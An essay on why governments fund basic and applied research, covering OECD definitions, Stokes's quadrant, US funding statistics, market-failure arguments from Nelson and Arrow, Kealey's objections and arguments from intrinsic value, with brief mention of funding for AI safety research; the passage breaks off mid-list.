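# Public funding for basic and applied research: the overhead argument and the case of AI safety

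## What are basic and applied research, and who pays for them?

Governments use taxpayers' money to fund both applied and basic research. Applied research aims at a stated practical result, such as a vaccine or a better battery. Basic research aims to understand something, with no particular application as its goal. A good reason for funding one is not automatically a good reason for funding the other.

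Suppose a health ministry has two proposals and money for one. The first team wants to test whether a known compound keeps resistant bacteria out of surgical wounds. The second wants to find out how bacteria sense that they have touched a surface. The ministry can estimate the wound trial's value from the number of infections, the cost of each and the odds that the compound works, but it has no such figures for the sensing study. If it ranks proposals by expected practical benefit, it will pick the wound trial nearly every time, and if every ministry does the same every year, work like the sensing study goes unfunded.

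So public money for basic research needs its own justification. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in 1964 that basic research should be treated as an overhead charge on the practical work it should eventually help. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, now face a choice like the ministry's, between general theory and engineering on the systems companies are building today.

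### The official definitions

National statisticians mostly take their definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under the manual, work counts as research and development (R&D) only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

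The OECD sorts R&D into three types by purpose. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done primarily to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical objective. Experimental development uses research and practical experience to create or improve products or processes, and produces some further knowledge along the way. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) uses the same wording in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), its main data series.

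Work on plastics includes all three. A chemist who studies how a family of small molecules links into long chains, and what properties the chains have, is doing basic research. She is doing applied research if she adjusts one of those reactions to get a material of a given strength, and experimental development if she works out how to run the reaction in a factory-sized vessel.

Development also has an outer limit, beyond which work no longer counts as R&D. The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) gives the example of an air-defence system that has passed its first tests. Building a trial batch for the armed forces to try out is "pre-production development" and falls outside R&D. If the trials reveal faults, the development work needed to fix them counts as R&D again. From 2016 NCSES stopped counting pre-production development inside US federal agencies,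 which lowered the figures by between $5 billion and $7 billion a year. In the 2023 business survey, some companies removed spending that they had been reporting as R&D but that did not meet the definition. The national total still rose that year, but it was noticeably lower than it would have been under the old reporting.

### Why the line blurs

The definitions depend on the purpose of the research, and the people involved in a project can have different purposes. The biologist in the ministry's second proposal may care only about how bacteria sense a surface. The ministry may care about infected catheters, because bacteria that settle on plastic are hard to kill. She would tick "basic" on a survey form, while the ministry could honestly record the same grant as applied research on hospital infection. The word "primarily" in the OECD's definition helps when one person has two motives, but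 not when the scientist and the funder have different motives.

Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton, thought the trouble came from placing basic and applied research at opposite ends of a single line, so that a project could move towards use only by moving away from understanding. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) he replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use guide it. The answers make a table with four cells, three of which he named after people.

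| | No use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur, on fermentation and disease |
| Does not seek fundamental understanding | No name (careful cataloguing, as in a field guide to birds) | Thomas Edison, on electric lighting |

Bohr wanted to know how atoms hold together and had no product in mind. Edison wanted a lighting system he could sell, and when he noticed a strange current inside his lamps, he patented a device based on it and left the explanation to others. Pasteur's work is harder to place on a single line between basic and applied research. In the 1850s a distiller in Lille asked him why batches of beet alcohol were going bad, and to find out, he studied what fermentation is. His conclusion that living microbes cause it changed biology and helped brewers and distillers.

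Pasteur's work is hard to classify under the OECD's definitions. He sought fundamental knowledge, which is the aim of basic research, but he also had an application in view, which the definition of basic research excludes. Official totals for basic research therefore include an unknown amount of work that funders paid for with a use in mind, and the totals for applied research include some fundamental science.

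A health ministry can easily justify paying for work in the Pasteur cell of Stokes's table, because the research questions come from the ministry's own problems. Much the same is true of mission-related basic research, which seeks understanding in a field that a practical programme is known to draw on, as medicine draws on genetics. This reasoning does not extend to work in Bohr's cell. Stokes wanted governments to give more weight to Pasteur's kind of work, which is a sensible reading of his table, but it leaves open how much funding Bohr's kind should get and from whose budget.

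### Bush's report and the linear model

*Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) is the best-known case for public funding of basic research. Its author, Vannevar Bush, was an engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office. President Roosevelt asked him in 1944 how the country could apply the lessons of wartime science in peacetime, and Bush submitted the report to President Truman the following July.

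Bush described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends. It yields general knowledge, which he called "scientific capital", and new products and industries depend on it. The United States had long relied on Europe for much of this knowledge and, with Europe in ruins, could no longer count on doing so. Bush argued that industry would not fill the gap, because companies work under commercial pressure. He also argued that basic research needs protection from the programmes that use it, because when people want results quickly, "applied research invariably drives out pure" unless policy prevents it. He proposed a federal foundation with stable funds that would support research in universities and leave scientists free to choose their questions. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, with a smaller role than he had wanted.

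Later writers drew the linear model of innovation from Bush's report. In this model, basic research feeds applied research, which feeds development, which feeds production. Bush did not set out the sequence as a formal model. The historian Benoît Godin argued in *The Linear Model of Innovation* (2006) that industrialists, economists and business schools developed it over decades, and that it lasted largely because official statistics used the categories of basic research, applied research and development.

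The main objection is that practical work also leads to basic research. Engineers had been building working steam engines for a century when Sadi Carnot, trying to understand what limited their efficiency, laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. Pasteur's distiller is another example. Most development work also draws on knowledge that engineers already have, and they go back to research only when they get stuck. If this is right, spending more on basic research will not necessarily produce more products, and a country can do well in industry for a time using science that other countries paid for.

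The objection shows that the sequence is not a general law, but it does less to weaken Bush's narrower claim that some technologies depend on earlier research done for other reasons. The physicists who worked out quantum mechanics in the 1920s were not trying to build switches, but transistors depended on their work. Whether anyone could have identified such research in advance is a separate question.

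### Who pays and who does the work

American organisations spent an estimated $993 billion on R&D in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. They spent about $145 billion of that on basic research, $180 billion on applied research and $668 billion on experimental development. The share going to each has changed less over seventy years than arguments about the shares might suggest.

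| Share of US R&D | 1953 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 9% | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Applied research | 25% | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Experimental development | 66% | 63% | 62% | 67% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because NCSES changed how it estimated the split for companies and universities in 1998, and for universities again in 2010.

The federal government funded most American basic research in every year from 1953 to 2012. Its share fell from 58% in 2000 to 40% in 2024, while the business share rose from 19% to 34%, according to *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), a report by the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Federal funding came to $58.8 billion in 2024, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological societies. Federal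 spending on basic research rose after inflation between 2012 and 2023, but business spending rose faster, the Board found in *Discovery* (2025). The business share is less certain than the federal share because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gets the federal figure from survey answers but models the figures for all other funders.

Universities do more basic research than any other sector. They carried out $64 billion of the $138 billion total in 2023 (46.7%), and businesses carried out $46 billion (33.1%), according to *Why University Research Is Crucial to US Competitiveness* (2025), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. The federal government paid for 53% of universities' basic research in 2022, and universities paid for 28% from their own funds, according to the National Science Board.

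Most of the federal money comes from agencies with a practical job to do, and Bush's single foundation for science never became the main channel. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reports that most federal R&D supports the missions of the agencies that fund it. The health department supplied 61%, or $27.1 billion, of the R&D money that federal agencies committed to universities in 2024, and the NSF supplied $5.6 billion. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts basic research at 24% of the $194 billion that agencies committed to R&D that year, which is about $47 billion. The NSF's entire R&D budget was $7 billion, so at least 85% of the federal commitment to basic research came from other agencies.

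The Association of American Universities, whose members depend on this money, sees a problem in the trend. In *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership*, Andrews and Shaffer warn that spending is shifting further towards development. They are right about the shift since 2010. After inflation, experimental development grew by about 84% between 2010 and 2023, while basic research grew by about 32%. But basic research still grew, and its falling share of a fast-growing total does not by itself show that a country does too little of it. The falling share may only show that software companies are spending heavily on products, since software accounted for 42% of US business R&D in 2023.

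China's total R&D spending overtook that of the United States for the first time in 2024, at $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion, according to the National Science Board's price-adjusted estimate. In 2000 it was $33 billion. But China's National Bureau of Statistics classed only about 7% of the country's 2023 R&D as basic research, nearly all of it done by universities and state institutes. That share implies roughly $60 billion, less than half the American figure for the same year. Companies do a third of basic research in the United States and very little of it in China, although differences in how each country's respondents label their work could explain part of the gap.

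### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, put the federal part of this system in question. On the figures from NCSES, the request would have cut federal R&D funding by 18.5% from its 2025 level. The cuts fell very unevenly:

- defence, 3.4%;
- general science and basic research, 30.6%;
- health, 35.5%;
- energy, 67.3%.

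The budget line for "general science and basic research" was $14.6 billion in 2025, but it covers only part of basic research, since most biomedical basic research falls under health. The Congressional Research Service estimated the overall proposed cut at 6%, much less than NCSES did, because it counted $181 billion in the request where NCSES counted $154 billion. Any single figure for the cut should therefore be given with its source.

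Congress rejected most of the president's proposal for 2026. It had funded the NSF for 2025 through stopgap measures and then a full-year continuing act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). In January and February 2026 it passed ordinary spending bills that gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for the year, a few per cent less than before, whereas the president had asked for a cut of more than half. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, got a slight increase.

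What agencies do can still differ from what Congress votes for. NCSES reported in September 2026 that R&D inside the government's own civilian facilities fell by 14% in fiscal year 2025, while R&D inside defence facilities rose by 16%. The continuing act funded that year, before any of the 2026 cuts could have taken effect. The figures cover only in-house work, not grants to universities.

### Two meanings of "overhead"

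Scientists usually use "overhead" in a different sense from Weinberg's, to mean indirect costs, which are the costs of buildings, equipment and administration that serve many projects at once. When a university wins a grant, it adds a charge for these costs. At a rate of 50%, a project with $100,000 of direct costs brings the university another $50,000. In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15%, against an average of 27% or 28%. The cap would cut the extra payment in this example to $15,000. States and universities sued, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026. Universities already pay some indirect costs themselves. In fiscal year 2024 they failed to recover $7.1 billion of these costs, out of $117.7 billion in total R&D spending, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures*. Indirect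 costs arise on every grant, basic or applied. Weinberg's overhead is a share of the budget for practical work that a government sets aside for basic research, and a government could raise that share while capping indirect costs, or do the reverse.

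## Why might private money buy too little basic research?

American companies pay for about a third of the country's basic research. The usual economic argument for public funding is that private money still buys less basic research than would be worthwhile. Richard Nelson made this argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Economists call this underfunding a market failure, meaning that ordinary buying and selling leaves undone something whose benefits exceed its costs.

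### Nelson and Arrow's argument

A company pays for research when it expects to earn more from the results than it spends. Nelson pointed out that this ignores what the results are worth to everyone else, which in basic research can be most of their value. His example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur gave some chickens a weak culture of the bacteria, and they fell ill but recovered. Later, not wanting to waste the birds, he gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He redirected his research to find out why, and the answer led to new vaccines for people and livestock. A poultry company that had paid for the work would have earned something from healthier chickens but very little from the other vaccines. Nelson therefore expected basic research to come mainly from companies with many lines of business, which have more chances to use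 an unexpected result.

Arrow explained why a company cannot simply charge the other beneficiaries. Suppose it runs expensive tests and finds that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests. A rival who reads the result and tries chemically related metals also benefits, as do the rival's customers. No workable patent law could let the company charge all of them. The company could try to sell the finding itself, but buyers cannot judge its worth until they know it, and by then they have no need to pay. The first buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

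Research can also fail, and a company cannot insure itself against that. Arrow compared the problem with fire insurance, where someone who has insured a building for more than it is worth has a reason to burn it down, or at least to be careless. Similarly, a company insured against failing to develop a product would have less reason to succeed, and the insurer could not easily tell bad luck from lack of effort. A large corporation can run many small projects and use the profits from the successes to cover the failures, but Arrow thought this only partly solved the problem. He expected companies to turn down some risky projects that would be profitable on average.

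Patents and secrecy help companies earn money from research by keeping other people from using the results. But any number of people can use the same finding at once, whereas a loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it. Once a finding exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it. Knowledge always meets the first condition and meets the second to varying degrees.

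Arrow expected these problems to be worse for basic research. Its results mostly feed into other research, and that use is harder to charge for, or even to value, than direct use in a product. A company might profit only by keeping the results from other researchers, which would slow the work that could make those results valuable. Nobody knows at the start which line of research is most promising, so it helps if people try many and share what they find. Competing companies have little reason to do that. Nelson added that basic research often takes a long time to become profitable, and a company worried about surviving the next few years may not be able to wait.

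In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his original argument but corrected one assumption. He had thought that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but American courts had since allowed many such patents. One covered every antibody that recognises a particular molecule on the surface of stem cells, which in effect gave the owner control of the molecule. Companies can therefore capture more of the value of basic research than he first supposed. He thought these patents made matters worse, because owners had used them to shut out competing researchers.

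### A worked example

Suppose a project would cost $10 million, earn the company that runs it $6 million, and give other people benefits worth $30 million. The company would lose $4 million, so it would decline. Society would then miss out on a net gain of $26 million, which is the $36 million in total benefits minus the $10 million cost. An AI company deciding whether to pay for safety research that its rivals could also use may face a similar calculation.

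Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name two tools for dealing with such cases, subsidies and stronger property rights. A subsidy of slightly more than $4 million would persuade the company to go ahead, so the government need not pay the whole cost. A stronger patent might also work. Suppose it let the company collect $5 million from users, but other users who would have gained $7 million went without rather than pay. The company would earn $11 million and go ahead, and other people would gain $18 million. The net gain to society would be $19 million, which is $7 million less than under the subsidy, leaving aside the cost of raising taxes.

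Now suppose the company would earn $12 million from the start. It expects a profit of $2 million and goes ahead without help. Other people still get their $30 million, but a subsidy would buy no extra research and would only move money from taxpayers to shareholders. Large benefits to others therefore justify a subsidy only if the research would otherwise not happen, or would happen on too small a scale. A government may struggle to tell a company that needs the subsidy from one that doesn't, because both have a reason to claim that they need the money.

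In an essay for the National Academy of Sciences' 1965 report to Congress, the University of Chicago economist Harry Johnson argued that people asking for money for basic research must show one of two things. Either its social return (the gain to everyone, including people who did not pay) is higher than the return on other uses of the money, or private funding would fall short of the best amount. A list of famous discoveries shows neither, because it leaves out what else the money could have bought and who else might have paid. A $10 million project can return far more than it costs and still be a poor use of a limited budget if a vaccination campaign would return more, say $50 million, on the same money.

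Nelson had already given an argument that bears on the second half of Johnson's test. Companies do some basic research, and they presumably stop when spending another dollar would earn them only a dollar back. Since other people benefit too, that last dollar is worth more to society than it costs, so society should buy more. Nelson admitted that the argument was not conclusive. It assumes that public and private basic research are interchangeable and that public research costs no more, and neither is certain. Even if both are true, the argument supports only spending more in total than companies do, which every rich country already does.

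### Kealey's case against public science

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, thinks the market failure is mostly imaginary. In *The Case against Public Science* (2013), his essay for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, he first argues from history that Britain led the world economy in the 19th century, and the United States overtook it, while both governments spent little on science. France and Germany spent more but did not catch up with Britain in that century. The British government began funding science seriously in 1913 and the American government around 1940, but neither country's long-run growth rate rose noticeably afterwards.

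The American government was never as absent as Kealey suggests. David Guston, a science policy scholar who replied to the essay, noted that public money supported the coastal survey, the Geological Survey, the army's weather service and the land-grant colleges in the 19th century. Many of the first American institutions for teaching and research in mining and geology also had public money, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990*, and the country's minerals industry grew with them. On Kealey's own figures, private sources paid for $265 million of the $346 million that Americans spent on R&D in 1940, which leaves nearly a quarter for government. Most of this public work had a practical purpose, however, so it is better evidence against Kealey's general claim than for public funding of pure science.

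The growth rates are also weak evidence, because a steady rate after 1940 could mean that public research did nothing, or that it replaced another source of growth that was running out. Llewellyn Smith (1997), then head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepts Kealey's claim that the early Industrial Revolution owed nothing to the science of Newton's time. But he says in *What's the Use of Basic Science?* that this is untrue of many later industries, such as electronics.

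Kealey's second argument is that using other people's research is expensive. He cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied 48 products that American companies had copied and found that copying took, on average, 65% of the money and 70% of the time that the original invention had. Much of the necessary knowledge was never written down. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of a new type of laser in 1971, he found nobody who had built one from written instructions alone. The scientists who succeeded had all visited laboratories with a working laser. Kealey adds that people can only understand new research if they do research themselves. He puts the cost of maintaining this ability at the remaining 35%, so that copying costs as much as inventing.

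This explains why companies do some basic research and even publish it. Kealey and the physicist Philip Moriarty argued about how much it explains in an exchange of letters, *Public Science—Public Good?* (2010). Kealey wrote that science is an "invisible college good", which only working scientists in a field can use and which they get access to by publishing their own results. He argued that they trade knowledge for their own advantage, so the trade needs no subsidy.

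Kealey's arithmetic is doubtful. Mansfield measured the 65%, but Kealey got the other 35% by subtracting from 100 and offers no measurement for it. The 65% also comes from industrial products, and the cost of copying a drug or a machine may be a poor guide to the cost of using a new theory. People can also benefit from research without copying it. A patient who takes a new antibiotic gains from the bacteriology behind it without understanding the science. Moriarty also objected that knowledge spreads between fields. He works on nanoscale physics and regularly reads papers by chemists and microbiologists. Public research also trains graduates who take their skills into industry.

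### Does public money replace private money?

Public money crowds out private money when it pays for work that someone else would otherwise have funded. The company that expected to earn $12 million is the simplest case. Donors may also leave a field once the government enters it, and a public programme that hires scarce physicists leaves fewer for companies. Kealey believes these effects are large enough to cancel the benefits of public science. His main evidence is a 2003 OECD study, *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries*, which compared 21 economies between 1971 and 1998. It found that business R&D was associated with faster growth, but public R&D was not.

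The OECD's economists called the second result surprising and warned against reading too much into it. Health, energy and university research might add basic knowledge that helps other people only after a long delay, which their method could not easily detect. Moriarty accused Kealey of quoting the result without the warning. Kealey replied that a benefit nobody can measure is not a scientific argument for spending money. He is right that such a benefit cannot count as evidence for the spending, but the OECD result is weak evidence against it, because a comparison of national growth rates would also miss benefits that went to other countries.

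Public research can also bring in private money, by giving companies something to develop. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) emphasises that this happened in computing, and that federal money also trained the industry's scientists and engineers. In 2000, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the statistical studies of crowding out and found mixed results, as one would expect if some grants go to companies that would have done the work anyway and others fund work that nobody else would.

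Kealey agrees that companies alone would not pay for all the research a country needs. He expects charities to fund the rest, as the Rockefeller Foundation did when it supported the development of penicillin. Guston doubted that charities had enough money. He estimated that foundations and similar donors gave American universities at most $4.3 billion in 2010. The federal government spent about $62 billion on civilian research in 2012, so donors would have to give more than ten times as much to replace it all. Kealey could answer that government funding crowds out donations, but the effect would have to be very strong to explain a gap of that size.

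Victoria Harden, a former chief historian of the NIH, replied that the United States had already tried relying on donors. After the First World War, chemists wanted a privately funded institute for medical research. Existing institutes did not want a competitor, the disciplines quarrelled over who would run it, and industry was reluctant to pay. The chemists' supporters went to Congress, which created the National Institute of Health in 1930. Harden also pointed to AIDS. When doctors first recognised the disease in 1981, they could suspect a retrovirus because researchers had recently found the first human ones, partly through federally funded cancer research. A federal programme that screened compounds as cancer treatments also identified AZT and the other early AIDS drugs. Harden acknowledged that private funders might have produced the same knowledge, but she doubted that they would have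 had it ready in time.

The two sides moved closer during the exchange. Kealey conceded that government would have to step in if charities failed to provide, and Guston agreed that research is not a pure public good. Nelson had already expressed some sympathy with Kealey's overall position in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, his 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Kealey's first book. But he called a complete government withdrawal "wrongheaded and dangerous", because business support for basic research is limited and fragile.

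### Why not live off other countries' research?

Nelson and Arrow wrote as if all the benefits of research stayed in one country. Manuel Trajtenberg, an Israeli economist, notes that large flows of knowledge between countries could change their conclusion. A government could leave basic research to other governments, just as a company can leave it to the government. Llewellyn Smith raised the same problem and mentioned the common claim that Japan had very successfully left basic research to other countries.

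In the worked example, suppose $27 million of the project's $36 million in benefits went to foreigners. The home country would spend $10 million to get $9 million in benefits, so it would do better to let another country pay. Every other country might reason the same way, and then nobody would do the research and all of them would be worse off.

The usual reply is that a country can only use foreign research if it does some of its own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed this idea for companies in 1989 and 1990, calling it absorptive capacity. Research and development gives a company people who can recognise and apply what others have found, as well as producing new findings. Lim (2000), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, described how companies build this capacity by doing their own R&D, keeping in touch with outside scientists, giving their researchers a scientific environment to work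 in and sometimes investing in basic research. This capacity varies by industry and scientific field.

The same reasoning applies to countries. A country with no immunologists would struggle to judge or adapt a new foreign vaccine technology, even if its inventors published freely. So countries have a reason to keep active researchers in the fields they want to draw on, and to train new ones. But a small country might do that with a modest programme and leave the most expensive discoveries to others, so the need for absorptive capacity gives it no reason to pay its full share. Governments can address this by agreeing to split the cost, as CERN's member states do.

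Absorptive capacity also supports Kealey's argument. If companies must do research to use other people's, they have a selfish reason to do some basic research, just as countries do. So the same idea that explains why countries should not free-ride also weakens the case for subsidising companies. Some case for subsidy remains, because a company will build only as much capacity as it can profit from.

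### How much, and on what?

Nelson and Arrow gave a good reason for governments to spend something on basic research. Kealey's objections make the likely shortfall smaller and harder to measure, but they do not show that private money would cover everything worth doing. The argument also bears on where public money will add the most. Llewellyn Smith concluded that moving it from pure to applied research would take it away from work that only governments will fund and put it where companies usually do better. His conclusion is sound where companies can expect to profit from the applied work, but less so for a treatment for a disease of the very poor, which may be practical but unprofitable.

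A finance minister would still not know whether to spend $5 billion or $50 billion, or how to divide it between astronomy and soil microbiology. Both fields produce knowledge that their funders cannot fully sell, but she cannot tell from this where the shortfall is largest. Officials may also choose badly. Arrow cited his colleague Charles Hitch's view that governments are also biased against risky projects. Arrow wrote that a government should, in principle, keep spending on research until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, but that nobody could do that calculation in advance. At most, he hoped governments would estimate the returns on past research and adjust their spending accordingly, and he expected even that to be very difficult.

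## Should the public pay for knowledge for its own sake?

Nelson and Arrow valued research mainly by what people eventually do with it. Many scientists would add that some knowledge is worth having even if nobody ever uses it. For example, astronomers answered a very old question when they worked out that the universe has been expanding for nearly 14 billion years, though the answer didn't lead to a new product. If an answer like that deserves public money, it must be because of its intrinsic value, meaning its value apart from any use.

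Robert Wilson, who directed the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, gave the best-known version of the argument for funding knowledge for its own sake. When a senator asked him in 1969 what the laboratory would do for the country's defence, Wilson said it had nothing to do with defence, except to help make the country worth defending. The British physicist Richard Jones, writing in 2014, called the answer "hugely disingenuous", because without the Cold War there would have been no Fermilab. Jones may well be right about why Congress paid, but the laboratory's research could still be valuable in itself even if Congress funded it for military reasons.

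Defenders of pure science often end up citing its uses. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon recommends astronomy because it helps farmers, sailors and generals, and Socrates teases him for fearing that people will think he is recommending useless studies. In *Justifying the funding of basic science*, Malescio (2007) quotes this exchange but then appeals to usefulness as Glaucon did, pointing out that quantum computing grew out of decades of basic physics. That may be a good argument, but it depends on the research eventually being useful, and an argument from intrinsic value has to justify the spending even if it never is.

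### Which truths are worth having?

A finding can be true and new and still not be worth paying for. In *Regarding scientific significance*, Magnus (2007) imagines a careful research programme to count how many times the letter "e" appears in a university library. The answer would be new knowledge, but nobody should fund the search for it. So anyone who says that knowledge is valuable in itself needs to explain why some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge.

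The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout say that truths about the physical or social structure of the world are valuable in themselves, which would give physicists a reason to look for a new particle whether or not the discovery had any use. Magnus objects that they give no argument for this. The philosopher Philip Kitcher once held a similar view but abandoned it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He now thinks a scientific question matters only because it matters to someone. It may bear on a practical problem or help answer another question that matters, or people may simply be curious about it.

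Syphilis research shows how a question can stop mattering. Before researchers found the bacterium that causes syphilis, they looked for clues to the cause in how cases varied with climate and season. Once they found the bacterium, they lost interest in the climate figures, even though the figures were still true.

Kitcher's view still leaves room for research with no practical use. A child who looks up at a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton wants to know what dinosaurs were like, not how fossils help geologists find oil. Her curiosity is a real interest that a government can reasonably serve. But on this view, a physicist who wants public money for a discovery with no practical use has to show that other people care about the answer, or would care if someone explained it to them, because being a deep truth is not enough to justify the funding.

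### Weinberg's comparison with the arts

Weinberg tried to put a figure on this kind of value in *Criteria for Scientific Choice II* (1964), which appears in the National Institutes of Health anthology *Science, Public Policy, and the Scientist Administrator*. He considered what he called the purest basic research, such as cosmology and elementary particle physics, which is so remote from application that no one can identify a single practical programme as its user. He suggested that a country might support such work in the same spirit as the arts and at roughly the same level.

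He thought science and the arts were much alike. A scientist or an artist works alone on something intensely personal, and the result, whether the theory of relativity or *Hamlet*, lasts and belongs to everyone. But he also saw an argument for favouring each. Science has an impartial test, because experiments and observations expose false claims, whereas art critics disagree as often as they agree and have no comparable way to settle disputes. If public money should go to the more responsible activity, science deserves more of it. But far more people enjoy the arts. Many more can take pleasure in Beethoven's Ninth Symphony than in Erwin Schrödinger's founding paper on quantum mechanics.

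Neither difference settles much. A physicist can check her answer against nature, but she can't check whether her question was worth asking that way, and the count of the letter "e" can be checked too. The comparison of audiences is a little unfair to science. Few people can read the score of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony either, but many enjoy it because an orchestra plays it for them. A good popular book or a museum does something similar for physics, although its audience is probably still smaller than Beethoven's.

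Weinberg's yardstick was an estimate that Americans spent around $2.5 billion on the arts in 1960. The estimate covered theatre tickets, books, the better magazines, good records, the performing arts and grants to artists. The federal government paid only a fraction of this, but he thought that did not matter because pure scientists, unlike writers and musicians, have nothing to sell to the public, so the public can only support them through its government.

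By Weinberg's measure, the purest research alone would have received more than federal agencies expected to commit to basic research of every kind in 1964. The National Academy of Sciences' *Basic Research and National Goals* (1965) put that total at about $1.7 billion, much of it for work tied to the agencies' practical missions.

Jones compared government spending on the arts and science and got the opposite result. In Britain the Arts Council received £450 million and the science budget was £5.8 billion, so matching the arts would have meant cutting science by more than 90%. The figures are not quite comparable, since the science budget also pays for practical research. Still, the answer evidently depends on whether one counts ticket sales. There is a good reason not to, since people who buy tickets, unlike taxpayers, have chosen to spend their money that way.

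Weinberg himself was not satisfied with the comparison. He pointed out that religion deeply satisfies more Americans than either art or science, so spending on religion could arguably be the yardstick instead. He called tying one budget to another "forced and artificial". He thought that support for pure science would depend in the long run on how many non-scientists learned to enjoy it. He believed that anyone able to take a university degree could follow some branch of science, and he pictured fan clubs for molecular biology and oceanography, like the existing groups of amateur astronomers and radio hams. But he doubted this would happen before the scientists of his day retired, so he turned to the argument that basic research is an overhead charge on practical work.

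### Is it fair to tax people who do not care?

Suppose a country has 100 million taxpayers, and its astronomers want a $100 million telescope to study the first galaxies. Twenty million of the taxpayers would each pay up to $8 to know what the telescope finds, and the other 80 million do not care. The telescope is worth $160 million to the people who want it, which is more than it costs, but a flat tax of $1 each would take $80 million from people who get nothing in return.

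John Rawls, an influential liberal political philosopher, at first thought it would be wrong to make the public pay for knowledge for its own sake. *Justifying Public Funding for Science* (Pamuk, 2018) explains that his *A Theory of Justice* (1971) separates spending that justice requires, such as the cost of a fair legal system, from spending that citizens merely want. Everyone must pay for the first kind. For the second, people should pay in proportion to how much they benefit, and the government should go ahead only if it can find a way to divide the cost that everyone accepts. Rawls took this unanimity rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. His only examples of the second kind of spending were the arts and sciences. He explicitly ruled out making people subsidise universities or opera for their intrinsic value if those people get no compensating benefit.

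Under his rule the 20 million enthusiasts would pay $5 each, and nobody would have a reason to object. But it is hard to find out who they are. An enthusiast who claims to be indifferent saves $5 and can still read about the first galaxies. If half of them do this, the remaining 10 million are willing to pay at most $80 million together, and the telescope is not built, even though it was worth more than it cost. Pamuk makes the same objection in general terms. She adds that even if everyone were honest, the rule would allow only the very narrow range of projects that leave nobody worse off.

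In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the political philosopher Brian Barry proposed deciding by ordinary majority vote instead. People could argue for science on any grounds they liked, including the value of knowledge for its own sake. A vote on the telescope alone would fail by 80 million to 20 million. But a government decides on many projects, and a football fan may accept $1 of tax for a telescope if the astronomy enthusiasts help to pay for his stadium. Everyone has a reason to accept this arrangement if everyone gets their way some of the time. It is less fair to a minority that keeps paying for other people's projects and never gets its own.

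Rawls later adopted a similar position. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he wrote that once a society has achieved basic justice, its voters "may devote large resources to grand projects in art and science". This answers the question of fairness reasonably well, because people who lose the vote are paying for a decision made by a fair procedure, not for someone else's idea of a good life. But it also means that voters may refuse to fund such projects.

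American politicians and broadcasters have urged the public to question spending on research with no obvious use. Pamuk describes how Fox News mocked federally funded studies of duck genitalia and of shrimp running on a treadmill. The shrimp researcher replied that the work was useful because the health of sea animals affects the safety of seafood. The duck researcher defended basic research as a whole, arguing that nobody can pick the important projects in advance. This defence can protect a small project from ridicule, but voters can still ask whether basic research as a whole is worth the money. It also works less well for a very expensive project. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it.

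### Pamuk's political argument

Pamuk thinks that Rawls, like Vannevar Bush in his 1945 report, overlooked the role of science in politics. Rawls treated science like opera, as something that people enjoy or do not. But science, unlike opera, can show that a pesticide is poisonous, and when officials act on such a finding, their decisions affect people who never wanted the research.

Pamuk's different complaint about Bush is that he decided for himself that the public good meant growth, jobs and better medicine, instead of letting citizens say what they wanted. He then claimed that scientists would deliver it by following their own curiosity, although no country had yet tried this on such a scale. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a reason to believe him. Polanyi compared science to a jigsaw puzzle in which only the people working on it can see which piece might fit next.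 Pamuk answers with the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists normally work within an accepted framework and resist ideas that threaten it. If the same scientists also control the grants, they can deny rival ideas any funding. The unpredictability of discoveries doesn't justify giving scientists this control either, because it would be an equally good reason to hand out grants by lottery.

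Her own justification rests on interests that all citizens of a democracy share, whether or not they find science interesting:

- Governments need facts to choose policies that work, for example on whether smoking causes cancer.
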